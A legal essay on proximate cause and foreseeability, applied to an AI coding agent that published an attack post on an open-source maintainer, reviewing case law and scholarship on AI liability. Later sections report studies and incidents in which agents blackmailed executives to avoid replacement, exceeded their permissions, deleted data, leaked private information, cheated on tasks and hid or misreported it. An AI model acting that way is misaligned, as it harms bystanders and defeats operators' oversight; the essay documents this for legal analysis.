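Courts broadly agree that proximate cause requires the general type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens or how bad it turns out to be. By 1875, American courts were saying that a defendant need not have foreseen the "precise form" of an injury. Cardozo likewise wrote in *Palsgraf* that a person who releases a force known to be destructive may be liable even if it takes an unexpected path.

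The rule about extent is sometimes called the eggshell skull rule. If a careless driver gives a mild knock on the head to someone who dies because of an unusually thin skull, the driver is liable for the death. By the same reasoning, an operator who should have foreseen some damage to a person's reputation could not escape liability merely because the post went viral.

Distinguishing an unexpected type of harm from an unexpected manner of harm is much harder. Three British decisions from the early 1960s, which American law students still read, show how fine the difference can be.

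In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and hot metal fell on floating cotton waste and set the oil alight, badly damaging the wharf. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water, though they should have expected it to foul the wharf's slipways. The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, held that the defendants were not liable for the fire. It treated fouling and fire as different types of harm, even though both damage property.

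The decision replaced the rule in *Re Polemis* (1921), under which a careless person was liable for all the direct results of an act. In that case, a falling plank unexpectedly caused a fire that destroyed a ship, and the defendants had to pay for the ship.

*Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963) reached the opposite result. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps, while they took a tea break. Two boys went in, and a lamp fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one of the boys, aged eight, fell in and was badly burned. The lower courts rejected his claim because nobody would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords allowed it because a child playing with a paraffin lamp might obviously get burned, and the explosion was only an unexpected way for that to happen.

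A year later the English Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A factory worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a cauldron of molten liquid at about 800°C. A splash was foreseeable, but nobody was hurt by one. A minute or two later, the heat caused a chemical change in the cover that released steam, and the cauldron erupted over a man standing nearby. He lost his case because the court refused to treat the eruption as a variation on a splash, even though he was burned and a splash could foreseeably have burned him.

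*Doughty* is difficult to reconcile with *Hughes* because in each case the claimant suffered foreseeable burns through a process that nobody expected. One possible explanation is that the boy in *Hughes* was burned by the source of danger that the workers had carelessly left within his reach, while the chemical reaction in *Doughty* was a separate danger that nobody then knew about. Another is that the judges in *Doughty* described the facts in more detail.

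American courts have similar trouble. A Connecticut court quoted by Abungu asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". Abungu also reports that some claims fail because an unexpected chain of events caused the harm, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that the manner of harm need not be foreseeable.

### The risk standard

Under § 29 of the Restatement (Third), a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. This rule, which lawyers call the risk standard or "harm within the risk", is meant to avoid asking directly what was foreseeable.

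The idea is at least as old as *Gorris v. Scott* (1874). A shipowner had ignored rules that required pens for animals on board, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep into the sea. Pens would have saved them, but the rules existed to stop animals from infecting each other, so the claim under them failed. In an example from the scholar Robert Keeton, a cook leaves rat poison near a stove. The cook is liable if the poison gets into someone's dinner, but not if the heat makes it explode and the explosion injures a delivery man, because the risk of explosion was not the reason to keep poison out of the kitchen.

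In a case about an agent, much therefore depends on what carelessness the claimant alleges. If the only complaint were that the Rathbun operator had poorly isolated the agent's virtual machine, the attack on Shambaugh would fall outside the risk, because better isolation protects against leaks of the operator's data. If the complaint is that nobody reviewed the agent's posts, the attack is much closer to the kind of harm review is meant to prevent. A claimant who complains about the line "Don't stand down" in the persona file would argue that a fight with somebody was the foreseeable result.

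### How general should the description be?

The risk standard narrows the dispute but doesn't end it, because someone still has to describe the risk. *Foreseeability Conventions* (Witt and Savige, 2023) illustrates this with a disaster in Buffalo, New York. One night in January 1959, ice and a strong current tore a badly moored cargo ship loose. It hit a second ship, and both drifted into a drawbridge that nobody had raised because the operator had gone to a tavern. The wreckage dammed the river and flooded property for miles upstream.

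Hardly anyone would have predicted that sequence of events, but it was foreseeable that a badly moored ship would damage property along the river. Judge Henry Friendly used the more general description and held the defendants liable. He reasoned that a person who creates a large risk of small damage should also be liable for a less likely, larger loss if it is of the same general sort, comes from the same forces and affects the same class of people.

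Clarence Morris, a torts scholar, identified the problem in 1952. No jury would call a very ordinary accident unforeseeable or a very freakish one foreseeable. Any accident in between seems unforeseeable when described in detail and foreseeable when described generally. Morris found "no authoritative guide to the proper way to describe facts". The legal philosopher Michael Moore calls this the "multiple description problem" and thinks it makes foreseeability incoherent as a test of proximate cause. A comment on § 29 discusses how generally to describe harms but gives no formula.

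Witt and Savige accept the problem but think that courts manage it through conventions. For example, courts describe harm more generally in tort than in contract. In the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, and the miller could not recover lost profits because the carrier had not been told of the special circumstances. Contract law uses this stricter test because the parties choose their own obligations and can warn each other about unusual losses. Tort law sets obligations for the public and aims to compensate victims and deter carelessness, so a more general description of harm suits it better.

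The difference could matter to an operator whose agent mishandles a customer's order. If the customer sued for breach of contract, the court would ask whether the parties had that particular loss in mind, but a stranger suing in tort for damaged property would only have to show that damage of that general type was foreseeable.

Some legal rules make foreseeability almost irrelevant. The Buffalo litigation also included a claim for extra costs incurred because the blocked river left grain stuck on a ship. The court rejected it under the usual limits on pure economic loss, however predictable the loss might have been. The same rule would apply to many claims against operators.

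Moore objects that people can describe any event in so many ways that no convention could control the choice of description. Witt and Savige reply that judges and juries choose only between the descriptions the two sides propose, and pick whichever better serves the purposes of the relevant area of law.

The same harbour fire gives some support to this reply. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), the owners of two ships damaged by the fire brought their own claim and won, on evidence that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. The wharf's owner, who lost the first case, had a reason not to argue that there, because if burning oil was foreseeable, its own men should not have been welding above it.

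Witt and Savige acknowledge, though, that conventions form only where similar cases keep coming up. There is no settled way to describe a publication that an AI agent made on its own initiative. MacKenzie, a retired judge, argues in *AI Tort Liability* (2025) that an AI system's behaviour can be reasonably foreseeable without being perfectly predictable. This fairly states the rule about manner, but it leaves open how much of the behaviour has to be foreseeable.

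### The Rathbun post at four levels

The harm to Shambaugh can be described at several levels of detail. All four descriptions below are true if the agent acted alone.

| Description of the harm | Could a reasonable operator have foreseen it in February 2026? | Is it the right level for proximate cause? |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent writes an 1,100-word attack on a maintainer over a rejected contribution | Almost certainly not | No, it includes the exact manner |
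| A combative agent publicly attacks someone who gets in its way | Arguable, and it depends on the persona file | Possibly |
| An agent that posts without review publishes false and damaging claims about a real person | Probably | Possibly, and the best fit with *Hughes* |
| An unsupervised agent that can publish will publish something harmful | Yes | No, it includes almost any harm |

The operator would prefer the first description, which is accurate, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind. But under that description, the operator would have to have foreseen the length of the post, the target's job and the reason for the quarrel. If courts demanded that much, the boy in *Hughes* and the flooded property owners in Buffalo would have lost.

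The fourth description, "something harmful," is too broad. It covers a leaked password, a stolen photograph and dangerous medical advice as well as an attack on Shambaugh. If a court accepted it, proximate cause would no longer limit liability. *The Wagon Mound* rejected a similar argument, under which the wharf's owner would have won because some property damage was foreseeable. The description still helps Shambaugh at the breach stage, where the jury is supposed to consider everything that might have gone wrong.

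The dispute would mainly be over the second and third descriptions. Language models often invent facts, and a blog that nobody checks will publish them. If the foreseeable harm is false and damaging claims about a real person, the Rathbun post qualifies, because it presented invented details as fact to discredit Shambaugh. Friendly's test also supports finding the harm foreseeable, because the agent damaged someone's reputation by posting without review, and the victim was one of the people it had been sent to deal with.

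The operator would cite *Doughty* and argue that an agent getting a fact wrong is like the foreseeable splash, while an agent researching a man's past and building a case against him is like the unforeseeable eruption. The operator could also cite Cardozo's suggestion that the law might treat a case differently when conduct that threatens a minor interest, such as a small amount of property, unexpectedly damages a different kind of interest, such as someone's bodily safety. A badly supervised coding agent mainly threatens to waste maintainers' time and break their software, while Shambaugh is complaining about harm to his reputation.

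That argument is much weaker here because the operator also told the agent to blog often and to respond to people without asking. It would be strong if the agent could only submit code. When an agent has a blog and is told to answer its critics, damage to someone's reputation is one of the more obvious things that can go wrong. A claimant could also rely on the second description if the operator wrote the combative lines in the persona file or knew about them. If the agent added those lines itself, the third description would serve the claimant better because it does not depend on the agent's temperament.

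A jury would probably be allowed to choose the third description, because tort law tends to describe harm in general terms and the operator's alternatives depend heavily on details. A judge could end the case earlier by using a narrower description to find that the operator owed no duty. That risk varies by state. In Minnesota, close questions about foreseeability go to the jury. In *Cavanaugh's Sports Bar v. Porterfield* (2020), by contrast, Indiana's supreme court held that a bar owed no duty to a man hurt in a fight in its car park at closing time, because the staff had no warning that a fight was about to start. That rule concerns businesses and their visitors, but an operator who never read the agent's drafts could try to invoke it, since they would have had no warning either.

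## How do legal scholars answer the claim that nobody could have predicted the agent?

An operator could accept everything the courts have said about types of harm and still insist that an AI agent is different from a badly moored ship, which goes where the current takes it. Even the company that trained a language model cannot fully explain or predict everything it does, so the operator would say that a hobbyist had no chance of predicting it.

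Lawyers have debated versions of this claim since the 1990s. Most were thinking about developers, and often about self-driving cars or medical software. Their answers therefore need testing before anyone applies them to the person behind MJ Rathbun, who trained no model and caused no physical injury.

### The argument that there is a gap

In 1996 the lawyer Curtis Karnow argued that networks of software agents would tangle causes so badly that courts could not identify a responsible human. He proposed a registry that would certify agents and pay for the harm they did. Later writers made a similar argument about machine learning. According to Abungu, Yavar Bathaee starts from the "black box" problem, which is that people cannot follow how a large model gets from its input to its output. Such a model can find patterns too complex for anyone to visualise and act on them faster than anyone can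 check. Bathaee doubts that the law can expect a reasonable person to foresee what a model will do if its builders cannot.

Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that unpredictability also makes it hard to judge a developer's precautions. If nobody can list the ways a system might cause harm, nobody knows which tests or safeguards would be enough, so it is hard to call a developer careless for leaving one out. They also think that when a human mishandled the system, its unforeseeable behaviour will often break the causal link between the mistake and the harm. Matthew Scherer, whom Abungu places in the same group, proposed in 2016 that a government agency should certify AI as safe, with strict liability as the usual rule for uncertified systems.

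Andrew Selbst's 2020 article is closer to the operator's situation because it concerns people who use AI. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) cites it both for the view that unpredictability makes negligence a poor fit and for the rule that a defendant need only foresee the category of harm. These positions are compatible, since a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool may know that it is sometimes wrong but have no way of telling when.

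That is a serious problem for the doctor, but a much smaller one for someone whose agent writes for the public. Herbosch explains that people who cannot follow a system's reasoning can supervise it only by checking its output, if there is a way to do so that humans understand. A person can check a blog post by reading it. Anyone who read the Rathbun draft would have seen that it attacked a named person, without knowing anything about the model. Benhamou and Ferland's point about precautions is also much weaker here, because reading posts before they go up works regardless of why the agent wrote a bad one.

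Review has limits, though. If the agent had written a calm, plausible article about Shambaugh with two invented facts, an operator could have read it carefully and noticed nothing wrong.

### Is a foreseeable category of harm enough?

Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, thinks most of the supposed gap in liability comes from "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that a sufficiently new technology must need new law. Negligence has never required a defendant to foresee the exact harm. People know that AI systems make errors, and they can usually say what an error would lead to, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash. Relying on such a system is therefore an ordinary decision to take a risk. Courts likewise consider whether doctors took risks they shouldn't have, even though doctors aren't expected to save every patient.

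The argument depends on Herbosch's explicit assumption that current systems are "weak" AI, limited to specific tasks, so their harms are easy to name. He accepts that this may change as agents become more autonomous, and that a future "strong" AI might behave so unexpectedly that even the category of harm would be unforeseeable.

MJ Rathbun already strained that assumption in February 2026, since the same agent could fix code, research a stranger's past and write a polemic about him. Ramakrishnan, who also defends negligence, calls today's general-purpose models "polymathic" and draws a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with Herbosch's. The developer of a narrow model only has to consider misuse within one field, but a general model can be misused and modified in so many ways that its developer has a far harder time foreseeing them.

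An operator can narrow that range further because it gives one agent a job and a particular set of tools, whereas the developer releases a model to many people for many purposes. An agent that can only submit code can waste a maintainer's time or break some software. If it also has a blog, it can defame people, and if it has a payment card, it can spend money. The operator can work out these kinds of harm from the list of permissions without understanding the model.

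This argument works less well as the agent's permissions become broader. An agent with an unrestricted web browser and the ability to open accounts can do most of what a person can do online. The only category that covers all of it is "something harmful", which is too broad for proximate cause. A claimant would then have to rely on more specific warning signs, such as a combative persona file or an earlier quarrel.

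The victim would still have to establish a duty. Herbosch finds that "deployers", his term for those who put an AI system to use, which covers operators, owe no general duty of care. Their duty depends on their relationship with the victim, such as that between a doctor and a patient, or a company and a customer its chatbot misinforms. Without such a relationship, they owe only the general duty concerning physical harm.

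Herbosch also argues that a deployer should owe more care when the decision to rely on the AI was freer and better informed. The standard should come close to strict liability for a doctor who understands the limits of a simple classification tool. It should be looser for someone using a system too complex to assess properly, such as a self-driving car. How informed a deployer is depends on what the developer disclosed, how complicated the system is, where it is used and how much relevant experience the deployer has.

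A hobbyist would welcome this approach, because agents are complicated and free software comes with few explanations. The Rathbun operator would benefit less than a beginner, because someone who can set up an agent in its own virtual machine knows a fair amount about agents. The rule could also reward people for staying ignorant. Courts could avoid that by asking what the operator should have known, as negligence law already does. Herbosch himself worries that current law may give deployers too little incentive to act responsibly when a system is very complex.

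Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that many tort rules never require a court to look inside the black box. Whether the defendant acted reasonably is an objective question, and so is whether a product's design is defective. Liability for defamation or invasion of privacy can also depend on the outcome, without any inquiry into how the AI reached it.

This is a good answer to an operator who says that no court can judge the case until someone explains why the agent wrote the post. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the post was unforeseeable, because whether conduct is reasonable depends partly on what the person could have expected. Abraham and Sharkey also expect any single rule for all AI to fail, and would use negligence, products liability, strict liability or legislation depending on the setting and the kind of harm. If they are right, a rule that suits a large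 developer may be wrong for someone running one agent at home.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence with reservations, because it leaves some victims without a remedy and can make carelessness expensive to prove. To address the problem of proof, Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model did something clearly flawed, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The proposal builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets juries infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens because someone was negligent.

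The doctrine would add little to a case against the Rathbun operator, who has already admitted to not reading the post. The parties would argue about whether that was careless, and an inference about what probably happened cannot settle that question. The doctrine would help more against an operator who says nothing and has deleted the logs, although that operator could still blame the model's training.

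### Abungu's argument from developers' choices

Abungu agrees that unpredictability should not defeat a negligence claim, but thinks that other scholars have not fully explained why courts should respond to it by treating more harms as foreseeable, and not fewer. Abungu's explanation is that developers made the systems unpredictable. The argument has four steps:

1. Engineers work by abstraction. They define a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, and leave everything else out. A coffee machine turns water and beans into coffee, and its designer need not consider where the beans come from. Selbst and two co-authors, from whom Abungu takes this example, treat each such boundary as an implicit claim about who is responsible for what.
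2. Developers chose transformers, the complex architecture behind today's language models, because they perform well. More transparent designs exist, such as simple decision trees, but they are less accurate or harder to scale. The opacity therefore follows from a decision to put performance first.
3. Developers also chose to give models objectives and let them work out how to meet them. In reinforcement learning, for example, the developer specifies a reward and the model tries out strategies for earning it. The model's autonomy follows from that decision.
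4. A company that makes a product unpredictable for its own benefit should not be able to use the unpredictability as a defence. Where foreseeability rules would protect it, courts should relax them in the victim's favour.

Abungu considers the objection that opacity is inherent to these systems because of emergent behaviour and the limits of what designers can know. He finds it persuasive but incomplete, because building a deep learning model is itself an extremely complex form of abstraction, and a developer who ignores known risks is making a choice. Others might point out that AI companies spend heavily on interpretability, the effort to understand what happens inside models. Abungu replies that they do this to repair a problem they created, and that it still comes second to performance. He answers the objection that the whole industry builds models this way by arguing that courts have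 often found an industry's usual practice to be careless.

The weakest part of the argument is the suggestion that developers had an alternative. A decision tree can't write software or hold a conversation, so developers had to choose between an opaque agent and no agent. Abungu partly accepts this when explaining that victims should not have to trace their injuries to a particular design choice because the risks of abstraction are inseparable from its benefits. The remaining argument, about fairness, gives a good reason for developers to pay for unexpected harm but does not show that they could have foreseen a particular harm.

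Abungu would change only the duty stage. In one of his examples, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, the patient dies, and the family sues the developer.

| How judges decide duty | Example | Abungu's change | Effect on the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| They presume a duty | Oregon | None | The claim proceeds, as it would now |
| They presume a duty unless policy reasons outweigh it | Iowa, Nebraska | Only extraordinary reasons would count, such as national security | The developer could no longer avoid a duty by pointing to the social value of AI in health care |
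| They examine the particular facts | New York | Judges would treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable | The family would not have to show that anyone could have predicted this scheduling error |

Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with human intentions or values. Abungu cites Kentucky, which moved toward broader categories in 2013 because judges had been dismissing too many claims before trial.

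Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to taking foreseeability out of duty. They think it unfair to make people guard against harms they could not foresee, and pointless because nobody takes precautions against such harms. Abungu replies that the jury would still consider foreseeability when deciding breach and proximate cause. He partly accepts the point about precautions, but says that compensating victims is a separate goal and that developers might respond by building more transparent systems. He answers the worry that his proposal would discourage innovation by saying that careful developers could still defend themselves before a jury, and that the change would apply only to personal injury claims against the developers of autonomous agents.

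The proposal is modest because it leaves the jury stages alone, but this also limits what it can achieve. A developer who can no longer argue to the judge that nobody could have predicted the error can still argue it to the jury. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested changing that stage too, so that a developer would be liable when it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise.

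### Does Abungu's argument apply to operators?

Abungu writes only about developers. The second and third steps do not apply to operators, who didn't choose the transformer or design the training. But the fourth step rests on a principle that might apply to them, which is that people who give up control because it suits them are in a poor position to complain that they had none.

The Rathbun operator gave up much of their control over the agent by telling it to answer critics without asking and by letting it run with a persona file it could edit.

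In one respect, the argument is stronger against an operator than against a developer. A developer could not have built a transparent agent that was equally useful, but the Rathbun operator had a real alternative. The operator could have let the same agent work on code day and night while reading only its blog posts and its arguments with maintainers, which would have preserved most of the project's value.

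Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury, so it would still exclude Shambaugh. But Christian Witting, one of the scholars Abungu relies on, says that tort law protects bodily integrity, property and reputation more strongly than purely financial interests. A victim of defamation could use that ranking to argue for extending the proposal, though someone whom an agent had cheated out of money could not.

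Another part of Abungu's reasoning may apply more easily to AI agents. He cites cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof because the defendant's own conduct had left the claimant without evidence. In one, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the hotel disprove causation, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. An operator who never watches an agent and keeps no logs resembles that hotel, so a court might fairly ask the operator to show that supervision would have made no difference.

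### Strict liability and punitive damages

Weil argues that negligence is too weak for the most dangerous AI. A victim normally has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, there may be no such precaution, and the developer would pay nothing even though it knowingly created the risk. Under strict liability it would pay anyway, so it would have to consider that cost before releasing the system.

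Weil also proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. No company could pay for a true catastrophe, so the prospect of compensating victims gives developers too little reason to be careful. Weil would let courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that arose from the same kind of danger, so that developers bear some of that cost in advance.

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while receiving only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis and the patient dies. If the developer must pay whenever this happens, it may stop offering diagnoses, even if they prevent more deaths than they cause. Weil answers that governments can subsidise the beneficial uses, but Ramakrishnan doubts that they could do so precisely enough. A developer deciding how freely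 its model should answer questions about safe doses of a medicine would still lose money on each harmful answer, however large its general subsidy.

Existing law is also an obstacle to strict liability. US courts impose it on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but Ramakrishnan notes that they have generally refused to extend it from those who use dangerous things to those who sell or distribute them. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity in common usage does not qualify as abnormally dangerous.

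An operator is a user, so the protection for sellers would not apply. A strict liability claim would still fail in a case like Rathbun's. The Restatement requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Reviewing a coding agent's public posts removes much of the risk that they will defame someone, and defamation is not physical harm. The common-usage exception will also become easier to invoke as more people run agents. The result might differ for an agent that controls dangerous machinery.

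Herbosch favours strict liability for developers on economic grounds, with some exceptions, because people harmed by someone else's AI usually cannot protect themselves. He rejects it for deployers because it is too inflexible to reflect how much each of them knew. Where society as a whole benefits from an AI system, he would spread some of the losses through insurance or public funds.

Punitive damages make even less sense against a hobbyist. They would deter a company that has assets and expects to be sued again, but a larger award would not deter an anonymous person with little money. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Rathbun operator's messages look more like indifference, at least before the post was published.

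### A hobbyist's best reply

A hobbyist who accepts that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable could still dispute how much of the agent's behaviour they chose. OpenClaw's default persona file invites the agent to revise it. The models came from companies with far more expertise, which had trained them to avoid abusive behaviour, and nothing in the Rathbun file told the agent to attack anybody. If those companies could not predict when a model would attack a stranger, the hobbyist could hardly be expected to. Ramakrishnan stresses that the developer created the agent's disposition to do wrong, which suggests that the victim should seek a remedy from the developer first.

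The hobbyist could add that the project was meant to benefit the public. It offered free fixes to scientific software and, by its operator's account, was an experiment. Herbosch thinks courts should consider benefits to others when deciding whether using an AI agent was reasonable. If every unpleasant surprise led to a lawsuit, people might stop running such experiments while large companies carried on.

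These points would probably persuade a court to expect less of a hobbyist than of a company, especially one new to agents. They do not fully answer a claim like Shambaugh's, because he would need to show only that a false and damaging post was foreseeable, not that the operator understood the model's disposition. The developer's share of the blame does not remove the operator's, because a jury can divide fault between them. The operator also typed the instruction "you respond, dont ask me", which was not a default setting.

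The argument that nobody could have predicted the agent is much stronger for a more careful operator. Suppose someone gives an agent permission only to submit code, writes a polite persona file and checks its work every evening. One night the agent finds a way to open a blog account and publishes an attack on a maintainer. The operator never chose to let it publish, and nothing in the agent's permissions suggested a risk of defamation. A negligence claim would depend on whether people who run agents already had reason to know that agents sometimes exceed their permissions.

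## What could an operator have known about how agents behave?

Courts judge what was foreseeable as of the day the defendant acted. The English case *Roe v. Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two men left paralysed by spinal anaesthetics that a hospital gave them in 1947. Disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through cracks too fine to see, a danger that doctors learned about only a few years later. The patients lost, and Lord Justice Denning said that judges "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital that continued the practice after the warning could expect to be found negligent.

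Courts judge an operator by what a reasonable person could have known at the time. The agent MJ Rathbun published its attack on Shambaugh on 11 February 2026, and someone running a similar agent in December 2026 has far more evidence of how agents behave.

Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge, which is what the operator knew, from constructive knowledge, which a court attributes to the operator because a reasonable person would have had it. The older Restatement (Second) of Torts divides constructive knowledge in two. A person has "reason to know" something if a reasonable person would infer it from the information they already hold. A person "should know" something if a reasonable person would have found it out. An operator who read a warning and ignored it had reason to know of the danger, while one who never opened the page may fall under "should know."

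### Warnings before the Rathbun post

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the best-known early warning, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. It had 16 models from several companies act as an email assistant at a fictional firm, with harmless business goals and the power to send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the firm planned to replace the assistant with a system that had different goals, and the assistant came across evidence that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair.

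Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times for each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. A few models rarely or never did. Nobody had instructed the models to blackmail anyone. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the clash of goals, no model blackmailed the executive. In a similar control for leaking confidential documents, one model leaked them in one run out of 100.

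An explicit instruction not to use people's personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate only from 96% to 37%. An operator who knew of this result could not have assumed that the rules in the Rathbun persona file against being an "asshole" or leaking private information would hold.

In both the scenario and Shambaugh's case, an agent with an ordinary goal met a person who stood in its way, searched for personal information about that person and used it against them. Anthropic warned users as well as developers about giving models both a lot of information and the power to take important actions that nobody monitors. A reader of the whole study would have learned that this kind of conduct was possible, but also that Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use and expected it to be rare.

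The study reached people who don't read research through the news. Fortune (2025) covered it on 23 June, and so did the local television station FOX 29, in *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*. Neither report proves that a particular hobbyist heard about the study, but a claimant could use them to show that the danger was public knowledge.

OpenClaw's developers gave their own users a more direct warning. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a documentation page in place by 4 January, states that the agent can "send messages to anyone" if it has access to WhatsApp. It describes how an early agent posted a list of its owner's files to a group chat. The first step it gives users "if your AI does something bad" is to stop the agent. Its suggested rules for agents include "When in doubt, ask before acting". The Rathbun operator told the agent the opposite and left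 it running for six days after the attack.

However, the page is mostly about security, specifically strangers who trick the agent into giving away its owner's secrets. An operator could fairly say that the page gave notice of hackers and leaks, but not of the risk that the agent might act against a stranger on its own.

A news story published a week before the Rathbun post is harder to dismiss. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. Boyd blamed badly made software. Whether a bug or a choice by the model caused this makes little difference to foreseeability, because either way the story showed that an agent with a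 harmless job and a messaging account could bother people who had nothing to do with the job.

By 11 February, a reasonable operator could have learned that an agent might contact strangers unprompted, and that models in a laboratory had used personal information against people. No report on this record described an agent in ordinary use publicly attacking a stranger. The evidence is weak if a court requires the operator to have foreseen a combative agent attacking whoever opposed it. It is much stronger if the operator need only have foreseen an unreviewed agent publishing false claims about a real person, since people already knew that language models invent facts.

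### What operators learned during 2026

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) reports tests of the same kind of software that MJ Rathbun ran on. The team set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The study was still under way on 10 February, so the Rathbun operator could not have read the paper before the attack.

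Researchers documented eleven failures. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret that someone other than its owner had told it, but the secret remained in the mailbox. The agent then posted a proud account of the episode on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Agents obeyed most requests from people who were not their owners, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another disclosed its owner's bank account and Social Security numbers. In one case, agents passed libellous claims to each other.

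The study also contains good evidence in operators' favour. The agents very rarely acted on their own initiative and usually went back to their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to work autonomously. Faults in OpenClaw's scheduling caused some of this, but Shapira and colleagues did not see agents organise their own work after those faults were fixed, unless a human had explicitly told them to. The Rathbun operator had told the agent to schedule reminders, look for mentions of itself and respond. An ordinary user could plausibly be surprised by an agent that acted unprompted, but the Rathbun operator had tried to make the agent do so.

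Reports from ordinary use were also accumulating. In February an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article by Li in an actuaries' magazine, discusses that incident and another in which an agent escalated a dispute with an insurance company, which then reopened its investigation. The UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes what may be the same dispute, in which the agent sent an unrequested legal rebuttal. Another agent created a dating profile for its owner and began screening matches. These accounts are second-hand, but insurers and companies were reading them by mid-2026.

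Developers also disclosed incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Twenty-four of the cases come from public documents, 21 of them from the system cards in which Anthropic described the tests and risks of three new Claude models. METR believes that most of the 24 happened in real use. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both went beyond its task and took some step to hide it. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

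METR chose incidents that it found interesting or that public documents described in enough detail. The catalogue therefore shows what agents can do but not how often they do it. It also depends on what companies disclose, so worse incidents may have gone unreported.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which defines cheating as taking an action outside the task or against its rules in order to reach the goal. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. An operator who supervises an agent by asking "what code did you fix?", as the Rathbun operator did, may therefore learn very little.

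In August AISI disclosed an incident that closely resembles the Rathbun case. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that, during a cybersecurity exercise, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, created fake identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

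In 122 runs with seven models, AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test. These occurred in 10 runs, and 17 of them came from Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, turned off some of the developers' safeguards, and misconfigured some of the prompts by mistake, so these figures don't describe an ordinary deployment. In some runs, though, the agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task properly.

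### The figures from late 2026

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares 20 models by how often their agents cheat on what the company calls ordinary tasks. Anthropic and AISI had also compared models, but in a contrived dilemma and in cybersecurity exercises. The tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

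OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An operator who now picks a model with a high cheating rate for work involving the public will find it hard to argue that its misconduct was a surprise.

A low cheating rate is less reassuring for an agent that runs all day. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of tasks, and the tasks were independent, it would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. The real figure is probably lower, because Gray Swan built its scenarios to detect cheating and many everyday tasks offer no tempting shortcut.

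Cheating is also different from attacking someone. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests a connection. That is plausible, but the tracker's cheating score doesn't measure whether models that cheat when little is at stake do worse things when more is. A defamation claimant could use the score to show that a model disregards limits, but would still need other evidence about what it does to people.

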